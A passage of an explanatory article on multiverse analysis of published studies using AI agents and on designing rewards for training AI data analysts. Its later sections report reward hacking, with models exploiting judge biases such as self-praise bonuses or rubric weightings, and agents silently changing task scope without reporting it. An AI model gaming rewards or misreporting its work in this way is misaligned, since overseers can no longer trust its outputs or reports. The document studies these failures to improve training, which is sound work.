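Gao and Xiao tested the procedure on ten papers from a leading management journal, and got 1,755 specifications in total. They call the papers A to J to protect the authors.

| Paper | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Control variables measured after the policy change |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Standard errors too small |
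| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Standard errors too small |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Very few treated units |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Outcome known only for a selected group |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparisons with units already treated |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | None that overturns the result |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | How the model represents the treatment |
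| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | A rule for cleaning the data, and few treated groups |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Choice of significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Groups already on different trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | An apparent effect before the treatment |

The effect usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance, in Papers B and C mostly because of *clustering*. Suppose a policy applies to whole states, and a dataset covers 1,000 firms in ten states. Firms in the same state share the policy and the local economy, so the data contain far fewer than 1,000 independent observations, and an analyst who ignores this will get standard errors that are too small. When the agents accounted for clustering in Paper C, the p-value of the published result rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median estimate across the specifications was still about 1.2 times the published one,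 so the survival rate of 3% reflects weaker evidence rather than a smaller effect.

In five of the ten papers, the data contradicted a claim the authors had made about the soundness of their results. One paper said that clustering at the right level made no difference, but none of its main results stayed significant when the agents clustered at that level. But when authors had explained an important choice, the agents' results often supported it. These ten papers can't show how common such problems are, because Gao and Xiao drew only five at random and picked the others while building the system or because of their topic.

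Paper A estimates how a policy change on a single date affected later behaviour, by comparing cases just before the date with cases just after it. All 216 specifications gave a positive effect, which is far more reassuring than the handful of checks that authors usually report. But some of the paper's control variables were measured after the policy change, and two of them appeared to jump on that date. If the policy affected them, they are mediators, and controlling for them changes what the analyst is estimating. Without the controls, the typical effect was about half the published one.

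Whether Paper A's result is significant depends mainly on how one defines the outcome. With the published definition, 58% of the distinct estimates were significant, compared with only 2% with the alternative. The agents also tested all the estimates together by pretending that the policy had started on each of 172 other dates. The real date gave stronger results than nearly all the false ones (p = 0.035), though another AI model later rejected this test as unsuitable.

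Paper E did badly. It studies a treatment that groups adopted at different times, which can make a standard regression misleading. Suppose region A adopted a policy last year, and its outcome is still improving as a result, by 5 points this year. Region B adopts the policy this year and improves by 2 points. Using A as the comparison for B gives an effect of 2 - 5 = -3, so the policy looks harmful even though it helped both regions.

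The published estimate in Paper E came entirely from comparisons with groups that had already received the treatment. When the agents removed those comparisons, 84 of the 108 specifications gave an estimate in the opposite direction. Only one of the 84 was significant, so the data do not establish an opposite effect, but they give little support to the published one. Paper E also states that its results were similar without some of the treated groups, but when the agents left those groups out, the estimate fell to about zero.

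A survival rate can also make a conclusion look more reliable than it is. Paper J has one of the higher rates, with 91 of its 192 specifications (47%) supporting the published conclusion. But 90 of those 91 failed a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They showed an apparent effect before the treatment had happened, so the treated and untreated cases must have differed for some other reason. A reader who saw only the survival rates would think Paper J more reliable than Paper A.

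### A second model's verdict

To see how much these results depend on the AI model, Gao and Xiao repeated the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. On three of the other four, A, D and H, the two runs differed on which significance test to use. As a result, the survival rate for the first outcome in Paper D fell from 78% in the original run to 0% in the new one, while the rate for Paper H rose from 0% to 38%.

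The fourth disagreement came from the list of forks. In the original run, every specification for Paper I adjusted for the different trends in the treated and untreated groups. GPT-5.6 Sol never listed that adjustment, and its survival rate was 46% instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. That should help with missing options, but it would not settle which test is right for Papers A, D and H. When a third model, GPT-6 Astra, rated the options again, it approved none of the available tests for the main results of Papers A and D.

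### Choices that a fixed list misses

Another way to find the forks is to look at the choices analysts made. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built a system that reads the code of finished analyses and groups the choices it finds, without a preset list of categories. They applied it to 223 analyses of the soccer data, 204 by Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts and 19 by the original human teams.

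The system first extracts each decision from the code, then merges decisions that do the same thing under different names. It assigns two options to different forks if a competent analyst could sensibly do both in a single analysis, and to the same fork otherwise. For example, an analyst can drop players with no skin-tone rating and also control for position, so these belong to different forks. Dropping those players and filling in their missing ratings belong to the same fork, because an analyst would have to choose between them.

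The 223 analyses contained 317 forks, most of which only a few analysts had reached. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated the effective number of options at each fork, 1/(p₁² + p₂² + ...), where each p is the share of analyses that chose a given option, with skipping the fork counted as an option. An even split between two options gives 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.2. They called a fork *pivotal* if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and its effective number of options was above 1.5, which left only 17 forks.

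Bertran and colleagues had sorted the same AI analyses with a fixed list of decisions. ForkSCOPE found at least 91% of the decisions on that list, but the list lacked 60% of the decision points that analysts reached most often, including several that came up in more than half the analyses. Few people would think to list some of the missing choices, such as turning off all of a program's warning messages.

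Balaji and colleagues also estimated how much each fork contributed to the AI analysts' verdicts on whether referees are biased. How analysts calculated standard errors contributed the most, accounting for nearly a quarter of the variation the model explained. The choice of control variables, which critics of the soccer study have argued about at length, contributed very little. The analysts were not randomly assigned to these choices, so the estimates may partly reflect other choices that tended to go with them. Still, standard errors were also the main problem in Papers B and C.

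The count of 317 forks is approximate. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping on identical input, the count ranged from about 281 to 317. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same in a full rebuild. Human raters also found that some forks combined two separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

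Short lists are less of a problem for Agentic multiverse analysis, because its agents listed well over a hundred options for every paper. But the grid varies only four to eight of as many as 28 decisions and fixes the rest. An unlisted or untested choice can still matter, and neither the survival rate nor the invalidation rates would show it.

### Who decides what to include?

People can disagree about which specifications belong in a multiverse just as they disagree about a single analysis. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of research on digital technology and teenagers' well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their choices, so they ran their own on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and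 well-being among girls.

Rohrer and colleagues think that mixing estimands in a multiverse, as in a many-analysts study, is a problem only for some purposes. Researchers can include any analysis that the original authors might plausibly have run if they want to criticise a study by showing how much freedom those authors had, but not if they want to answer the research question.

Gao and Xiao's procedure deals with this objection in principle, because its survival rate excludes options that change the estimand, but an AI model has to decide which options those are. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol gave matching ratings to 74% of the technical options, such as the type of statistical model, but only 60% of the options about what to measure and in whom. A reader who thinks that the alternative outcome definition in Paper A measures something else would exclude the specifications that use it, which raises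 the survival rate from 30% to 58%.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) proposes that researchers first state which causal assumptions they are prepared to defend, then include only the specifications that fit them. With the soccer data, one set of specifications could assume that a player's club is a confounder and another that it is a collider. Readers could then see how much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about soccer and how much from statistical choices. The paper applies this approach to three well-known multiverses. One result still looked fragile, another had seemed unstable only because of specifications that the assumptions ruled out, and the verdict on the third was reversed. The approach is an improvement, but choosing between the sets of assumptions still requires evidence from outside the multiverse.

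Even in a carefully chosen multiverse, a survival rate of 47% does not mean the claim has a 47% chance of being right. Adding ten near-copies of a favourable specification would raise the rate without adding any evidence. Rohrer and colleagues discuss the alternative of treating every result in the multiverse as possible, which makes sense only if every specification is justified.

Rohrer and colleagues still consider the multiverse valuable, as long as people don't take it too seriously. They compare it to the textbook standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for an evenly split poll of 1,000 people. The true uncertainty is larger because some people refuse to answer and others answer wrongly, but the formula is a useful starting point.

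Modrák's complaint that the method lets researchers avoid responsibility is harder to answer, and it is more pressing now that a multiverse costs about as much as a restaurant meal. An author can report that a claim holds in 47% of specifications without saying which analysis is best. Gao and Xiao say that their system only shows how sensitive a result is and that judgement remains with the research community, but that leaves open who will judge 1,755 specifications.

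Someone could also use a multiverse to manufacture doubt, as Modrák fears. A company that disliked Paper C's finding could truthfully say that the finding survives in only 3% of valid analyses, and leave out that 95% agree on the direction and that the typical estimate is larger than the published one. Modrák's two conventions would make this harder. The first is to judge a multiverse by its worst specification, so a critic who included an indefensible one would discredit the whole set. The second is to count large size as a weakness, which makes sense because hardly anyone can carefully justify hundreds of analyses.

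The first convention seems too strict when the full results are public, because a reader who rejects an option can remove it and recalculate. In Paper C, for example, all eight specifications that reversed the effect used unmatched samples. Anyone who considers those samples unsuitable can drop them, and every remaining estimate has the published sign. The second convention is more useful because it would push researchers to test the few choices they can defend.

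Original authors are at a disadvantage because whoever runs a multiverse after publication seems to have the final say. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends that authors run one themselves, and that later analysts use their own to show when a finding holds instead of just declaring it wrong. Gao and Xiao want authors to have a chance to correct an assessment before anyone publishes it with their names attached. For now, Gao and Xiao have kept the ten papers' results confidential, which protects the authors but also prevents outsiders from removing a doubtful option and recalculating.

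## What to reward when several interpretations are defensible

Gao and Xiao leave it to the research community to judge what their system finds. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning can't do that, because a program has to score each of the many thousands of analyses the model writes. When defensible analyses disagree, some obvious scoring methods teach the model to hide the disagreement.

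In the soccer study, 20 of 29 teams (69%) found that darker-skinned players get significantly more red cards. Suppose that all 29 analyses are defensible, which is generous, and that a model has to say whether the same data support the hypothesis. The table compares five possible rewards. Silberzahn and colleagues did not study AI training, so the reward calculations are only illustrations.

| What earns the reward | Best answer on the soccer data | Habit it encourages |
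|---|---|---|
| Matching one reference conclusion | "Supported" | Giving the commonest conclusion every time |
| Matching the majority of analysts | "Supported" | The same, with no credit for a minority view |
| Pleasing a judge or satisfying a rubric | Depends on the judge | Writing what the judge tends to like |
| Agreeing with a large share of specifications | "Supported", or a vaguer claim | Making claims that are hard to contradict |
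| Stating how the results are distributed | "69% of analyses support it" | Forecasting what other analysts would find |

### Matching one reference conclusion

The simplest reward is 1 if the model's conclusion matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model can't predict which analyst's view became the key for each question, so over thousands of questions its best strategy is to treat the key as the view of an analyst picked at random. On the soccer question, always answering "supported" gets an average reward of 0.69, and always answering "not supported" gets 0.31. Matching the analysts' split, by answering "supported" 69% of the time, gets only 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. Training will therefore push the model towards always giving the majority answer, whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

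Using published conclusions as the answer key makes this problem worse. All 100 claims in Aczel and colleagues' project rested on a statistically significant result, so a model that always answered "supported" without looking at the data would have scored 100%, while the researchers who reanalyzed the data would have scored 74%.

An answer key can also contain several accepted answers. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind for AI data analysis. Eleven experts analysed 12 datasets, including the soccer data, then reviewed one another's choices and some proposed by GPT-4. This produced a list of 536 accepted decisions about which concepts to include, how to measure them and which statistical model to fit. The experts unanimously approved fewer than a third of GPT-4's proposals.

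The benchmark scores agents on precision (how well their choices match accepted ones) and coverage (how many of the accepted choices they reach in ten runs). An agent that makes the same safe choice every time can have high precision and low coverage. The 2024 models tended to do this, reaching less than 13% of the accepted statistical models and less than 27% of the accepted ways to measure the variables, though they did better when they could explore the data first. Gu and colleagues suggest that training models to get one solution right may have left them poor at producing several. Those figures are weak evidence about current agents, but rewarding precision alone would still encourage agents to make a narrow range of choices.

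BLADE did not score how agents interpreted their results. Gu and colleagues left this for future work because interpretation may depend on an analyst's subjective view of the problem. Bertran and colleagues have since used an AI auditor to judge whole analyses, including their conclusions. Other researchers have trained models rather than only testing them, using rubrics, stated confidence and sets of answers.

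### Matching the majority

If the answer key contains the majority's conclusion, "supported" always earns 1 and the nine dissenting teams' conclusion earns 0. Developers already use a version of this reward when they have no correct answers to train on. They have the model answer a question many times and use its most frequent answer as the key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the model towards the answer it already gave most often, whether or not that answer is right.

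The penalty for dissent also grows as agreement grows, according to *JURY-RL* (2026). A common training method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at that question, and divides by their standard deviation. If a share v of the attempts agree with the majority, the adjusted rewards are

agreeing: √((1 − v)/v)  dissenting: −√(v/(1 − v))

With 69% agreement, these are 0.67 and -1.49. With 95% agreement, they are 0.23 and -4.36, so a lone attempt that identifies a problem the others missed gets a heavy penalty. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model worked out the correct answers to two science questions, then gave "0" as its final answer to both. It received full reward because all its other attempts had also ended in "0".

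Even so, majority voting often works well in mathematics. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines many questions (256 in their main experiment), and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do lasting damage only if they push the model in a shared direction. On all five models tested, majority labels and correct labels pushed the model in the same direction, after allowing for noise.

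Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels did not change that direction either, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule did. The rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The equivalence holds only for single steps, and a full training run with correct labels still ended with better results.

Wilson and colleagues studied voting among a model's own answers to mathematics problems, so applying their result to data analysis is an extrapolation. If it holds there, isolated mistakes, such as misreading a code in one survey, would mostly cancel out, but a mistake that most analysts make on many datasets, such as ignoring clustering, would not. AI analysts may be especially prone to such widespread mistakes because they share habits and copy highly rated reports, as the 150 agents analyzing market data did.

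### Pleasing a judge or a rubric

A third option is to have another language model judge the analysis, usually with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0):

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ...)/(w₁ + w₂ + ...)

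An invented rubric for the soccer question could have four criteria, with weights from Gunjal and colleagues' scheme:

- The report says exactly which question it answers (1.0).
- It gives the uncertainty of the estimate (0.7).
- It gives a reason for each control variable (0.7).
- It avoids presenting referee bias as the established cause (0.9).

A report that meets every criterion but the last earns 2.4/3.3, or about 0.73. A report could earn full marks with either conclusion, which is an advantage over an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score. On a medical benchmark, training on this score did up to 31% better than training on a judge's score without a rubric.

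Rubrics can still favour one analysis. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. But one sample rubric requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. The research goal never mentions this method, which presumably came from the source paper, and a good plan that used a different one would lose marks. Similarly, a rubric extracted from one analysis team's report on the soccer data might require a control for the player's position, and so penalise defensible analyses that left it out.

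A model can also satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models compare their answers with the original models' answers. In the medical run with the more reliable training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

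Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics caused the problem. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubrics for data analysis could easily have the same imbalance, because it is much easier to write "discusses limitations" than to list every way a conclusion can mislead. A model trained on such rubrics might learn to add stock caveats to every report, even where they don't apply.

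The judge's quality also matters. With a weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run, while with the better judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the reward, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of their eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward kept rising while its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

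Models discovered a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. If that holds for data analysis, a model would probably be quick to discover a judge's preference for clear, significant findings, because competent analyses of real effects often produce such findings.

Researchers are working on defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group combined automatic checks on closed questions with rubrics on open ones and got better results than with either alone. These methods may make the judge fairer, but it still has to decide whether the player's position belongs in the model.

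### How a reward for striking results selects analyses

Suppose a judge gives 1 for a significant result and 0 for anything else, and the data contain no real effect. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An analyst who runs 20 tests and reports the best one earns the reward about 13 times as often as one who chooses a single test in advance.

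Tests on the same dataset are rarely independent. This usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, because a chance pattern that makes one test significant will often do the same for similar tests. Suppose the 20 tests are really four independent tests, each run in five almost identical versions. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If all 20 were identical, it would be 5%. The average number of false positives is still one per dataset, but they are concentrated in fewer datasets. Correlation can also raise the chance slightly. Two one-sided tests for effects in opposite directions can't both be significant, so they give a false positive 10% of the time, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests.

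Training can make this kind of selection even if the model runs only one test per attempt. If the model makes 20 attempts, each with a different specification, and only one result is significant, that attempt gets the reward and its choices become more likely. On the next dataset, a different specification will probably be the lucky one. If Wilson and colleagues' argument applies here, the effects of luck should mostly cancel out over many datasets. But training would still reinforce habits that make a significant result more likely on every dataset, such as using one-sided tests, underestimating standard errors and searching through specifications before reporting one.

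### Scoring the share of specifications that agree

A developer could replace the human analysts with a multiverse analysis and reward a conclusion by the share of specifications that support it. With Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 soccer models, "darker-skinned players get significantly more red cards" would earn 0.68. Rewarding a match with a randomly picked analyst creates almost the same incentive, because the average reward is the share of analysts who reached the same conclusion. Under both rewards, the model being trained does best by always giving the most common conclusion.

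The incentive changes if the model can choose how to word its claim. All 486 odds ratios were above 1, so "the estimated relationship is positive" would earn a reward of 1. Rewarding this weaker claim is good up to a point, since it is close to what most of the soccer analysts agreed on at the end. But "the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 5" would also earn 1, even though it gives the reader almost no information.

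A model that helps choose the specifications could raise its reward more directly by adding near-copies of one that supports its conclusion. The developer would therefore need to settle the list of specifications before the model sees any results, and would still have to justify what the list includes.

### Scoring a stated distribution

The developer could instead ask the model what share q of defensible analyses would support the hypothesis, pick one analyst at random, and charge the model the squared error. If the analyst supports the hypothesis, the loss is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected loss on the soccer question is

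0.69(1 − q)² + 0.31q²

| Stated share | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 69% | 0.214 |
| 100% | 0.31 |

The loss is lowest at 69%, so the model does best by reporting the actual split. The answer key can still contain one analyst's conclusion per question, as with the simplest reward. Asking for a percentage instead of a verdict is enough to stop the reward from favouring false unanimity. But the conclusions in the key must be a fair sample. A key made from published results would not meet this condition and would teach the model to overstate agreement.

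A score that is best, on average, when the forecaster states the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one to train models on questions with known answers. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

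p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right, and it then equals p². The model therefore gains by stating its confidence honestly and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule encourages the second. If the penalty were the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

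Damani and colleagues measured the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On questions like those used in training, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking an ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced the gap to 0.34. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, which is still large. A model that learned to state its confidence on mathematics might therefore still be overconfident about a new kind of dataset.

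Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to questions with several valid answers in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. In one experiment, the model listed three possible diagnoses for a patient and earned credit for each one on an accepted list. It averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, its first answer was less accurate (0.42 versus 0.50), so a user who reads only that answer would be worse off.

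A model that could forecast disagreement between analysts would be useful, because the finance and brain-scan projects showed that researchers predict it poorly. But a model could score well on this reward by learning how analysts usually behave, without becoming a better analyst.

### Why 69% is not the probability that the claim is true

A reader who sees that 69% of analyses support a claim may conclude that the claim is 69% likely to be true. *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake the "illusion of probability". Rohrer and colleagues warn against counting specifications as votes for this reason.

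Some of the disagreement among the soccer analyses was only about statistical significance, which depends on sample size. With ten times as many players and the same estimates, nearly all the analyses would find a significant relationship. But if an unmeasured variable is behind the relationship, it would distort the estimates from the larger sample just as much.

To turn the split into evidence about referees, one would need Bayes' rule:

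odds after seeing the split = odds before × Pr(split if referees are biased)/Pr(split if they are not)

A split of 20 to 9 would be unsurprising if referees are biased. It might be equally unsurprising if they are fair and the relationship comes from something the dataset measures badly, such as time on the pitch. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the split would provide no evidence about bias. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows why we can't infer the probability of bias from the share of teams that found the relationship.

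The same formula can therefore train a model to report either of two quantities, depending on the answer key. Damani and colleagues' questions had known answers, so the model's number estimates the chance that it is right. If the key contains analysts' conclusions, the number estimates the share of analysts who would agree. When a model trained on analysts' conclusions outputs "69% confident that referees are biased", the 69% may be an accurate forecast of agreement, but the model has wrongly labelled it as confidence that referees are biased.

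Hall and colleagues prefer to treat every justified result as possible. The basic reward in Puri and colleagues' experiments fits this view because it gives equal credit for every answer on the accepted list. On the soccer question, a model would earn full credit by reporting both conclusions, even if only one of the 29 teams had dissented, provided that team's analysis was defensible. The reward therefore depends on who decides which analyses are defensible.

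Another risk of asking a model for its confidence in each answer is that it may leave none for answers it didn't list. On trivia questions with missing information, Puri and colleagues' model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer was among them only about 27% of the time. An AI analyst that did the same in the soccer study would divide all its confidence among the interpretations it had thought of, even though the right explanation might be one that no team could test.

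### One right answer or several?

Auspurg and Brüderl would start by clarifying the question. If most disagreement comes from unclear estimands, a developer should write precise questions and reward accurate estimates. Rewarding any odds ratio within two standard deviations of the median of their 486 models (1.16 to 1.40) would cover most of those models and exclude the original teams' most extreme estimates.

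However, the verdict would be no easier to reward. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a significant result, so the lowest possible expected loss for a stated share is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, compared with 0.214 for the original teams. If a precise question restores a right answer here, that answer is the size of the relationship, not whether the hypothesis is "supported". This is a good reason to reward estimates rather than verdicts wherever the question allows it, although consistent estimates can still be wrong.

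The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Balazs Aczel disagree. They argue that several defensible answers will often remain and that researchers should say so. The brain-scan project supports their view, because its teams disagreed even about fairly precise hypotheses. So does the soccer analysts' unresolved argument about controlling for a player's club. A training program that accepted only one answer to such a question would reward the developer's opinion.

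Both positions can be right about different parts of the same analysis, and the order in which a developer applies them matters. In the study of marriage and heart disease, comparing people at a single point in time and following them over time gave results in opposite directions. A model trained to state a distribution could score well by reporting that analysts disagree about the direction, without noticing that the first comparison leaves out people who had already died. The two comparisons address different questions, and answering each separately would be much more useful. A stated distribution should then cover only the choices that remain open within each question.

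## Which parts of an interpretation can be checked

A developer can score parts of an interpretation even when they can't score the whole. The table lists seven checks, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Who or what can do it | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| The reported numbers match the code's output | A program | The report and the result files |
| The code does what the text says | A model or person who can read code | The code and the written method |
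| The analysis targets the stated estimand | A careful reader, helped by simulated data | The code and an estimand written down in advance |
| The method's assumptions pass their tests | A program, once someone has chosen the tests | Results where an effect is possible and where it isn't |
| The conclusion follows from the estimate | A program for the arithmetic, a reader for the rest | The wording, the estimate and the study design |
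| The report discloses the choices and their effects | A program or reader with the full transcript | The report and everything the analyst ran |
| The question and the measures are the right ones | People who know the subject | The measures and knowledge from outside the dataset |

### Numbers and the output they came from

The simplest check is to rerun the code, which is only possible if the analyst shares it. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, those figures rose to 77% and 91% when the authors had shared both data and code. "Approximately" was a lenient standard because it let a p-value move by up to 0.05, so a result that went from 0.04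 to 0.08 would have passed. A developer can require an AI analyst to share its data and code every time.

A rerun also doesn't show whether the report attaches each number to the right result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own computational experiments. Human annotators found that 53 of 211 numerical claims lacked proper support. Six of the 53 numbers were missing from the agents' files. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. For example, a standard deviation was reported as a mean, or a single run as an average over several.

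A program that only looks for the number somewhere in the files will miss nearly all of these errors. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on the matching entry in the files:

score = shared words/√(words in either × words in the paper's sentence)

If the sentence has eight relevant words, the label has four, and three appear in both, the score is 3/√(9 × 8), or about 0.35. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than all of them.

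Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims the program certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also supported. A reward that treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore penalise more correct claims than wrong ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the supported claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were supported. Requiring both to accept a claim seems accurate enough to use in training, provided that the claims they can't verify go to another check.

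### The code and the written method

A reader can also check whether the code does what the report describes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real cases where the code didn't match the paper, drawn from complaints in code repositories and attempts to reproduce published papers. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. Models had particular trouble when the paper left out an important step that was in the code.

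Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dude* that a model checking a paper against its code usually lists the paper's claims and looks for each one in the code, so it doesn't check steps that appear only in the code. In a data analysis, such a step might be a line that drops everyone who works fewer than ten hours a week. Their system therefore also has agents that start from the code and look for each important step in the paper.

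| Method (all using GPT-5.4) | Share of known discrepancies found | Share of reported discrepancies that were real |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents working in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| The same, with discussion and filtering | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Without the filtering, the agents raised too many false alarms about trivial details of the code. Even the best system missed a fifth of the cases, all of which somebody had already noticed. Most of the papers were about computer science, so the rates may differ for surveys or market data.

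Judges can disagree about this check even when each is consistent. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied came from a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra judges each paper's integrity with access to the agent's files. When they had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the same papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Each judge nearly always repeated its own verdicts, so the difference was not random noise, but nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

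When the code isn't available, a checker could give the paper and the data to another analyst and see whether they get the same result. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 studies and got a usable effect size for 169. In 24% of those, the model's effect size was within 0.05 of the original. Removing the methods section left the rate at 24%, and giving the model only the abstract lowered it to 22%. Either the methods sections omitted the details that mattered or the model made little use of those sections. Either way, a mismatch is poor evidence that the original code differed from the paper's description of it.

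### The analysis and the estimand

An analysis can match its description exactly and still estimate the wrong quantity. To check this, someone has to write down in advance whom the estimand covers, what the outcome is and which groups are to be compared. A program can then catch some mismatches with simple counts. In the study of American immigration policy, it could have flagged the teams whose samples were far larger than the prescribed groups.

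Simulated data can reveal less obvious mismatches between an analyst's code and the quantity it is meant to measure. Suppose a program generates soccer players whose risk of a red card depends only on their position, with more dark-skinned players in defence. As in the earlier invented example, code that measures the overall difference should return 0.8 red cards per 1,000 matches, while code that measures discrimination by referees should return about zero. Running the analyst's code on these players can show which quantity it measures, but not which one the original question was about.

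There is no good estimate yet of the error rate for this check. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor score it but did not compare the auditor's scores with independent reviews. Gao and Xiao report that some errors their reviewing agents caught were "silent scope substitutions", in which an agent changed the scope of its task without reporting it.

### Assumptions and the tests of them

A program can test many statistical assumptions. In Paper H, one of the papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, the treatment had been randomly assigned, so the agents could redraw the assignment and rerun the analysis with no real effect in the data. A sound method should then give an average estimate of zero. The published method gave an average of about four-fifths of the reported estimate, because it did not fully adjust for a difference between subgroups that existed before the treatment. With the full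 adjustment, the average fell to zero and the estimate from the actual data shrank by about 40%.

These tests have error rates. Even if all the assumptions hold, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In Paper A, the two control variables that seemed to jump on the date of the policy change had p-values of 0.046 and 0.048. Two such results are worrying if the paper had only a few controls, but could easily be chance if it had dozens. Tests on small samples often miss real violations. Rewarding a model for passing every test would encourage it to choose weak tests.

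The tests are also code, which can be wrong. Across the ten papers, Gao and Xiao's reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. Most were ordinary programming problems, but two would have produced wrong but believable numbers.

In one case, an agent labelled an invalid procedure a randomization test. A real randomization test compares the result with the results that other possible treatment assignments would have produced. If a policy applied to whole states, for example, the program has to reshuffle states, because reshuffling individual people would usually make the p-value too small. In the other case, an agent built a placebo test that the real effect contaminated, so the effect being tested was no longer zero.

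The reviewing agents caught both errors before any person reviewed the work. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed. To measure that, someone would have to plant known errors in the code and see how many the agents find.

Fixing a test can also change a paper's conclusion. In Paper A, the false policy dates were so close to the real date that most of the comparisons included the real date. After the code review, the agents moved the false dates further away, and the paper's overall p-value fell from about 0.1 to below 0.05.

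### Does the conclusion follow from the estimate?

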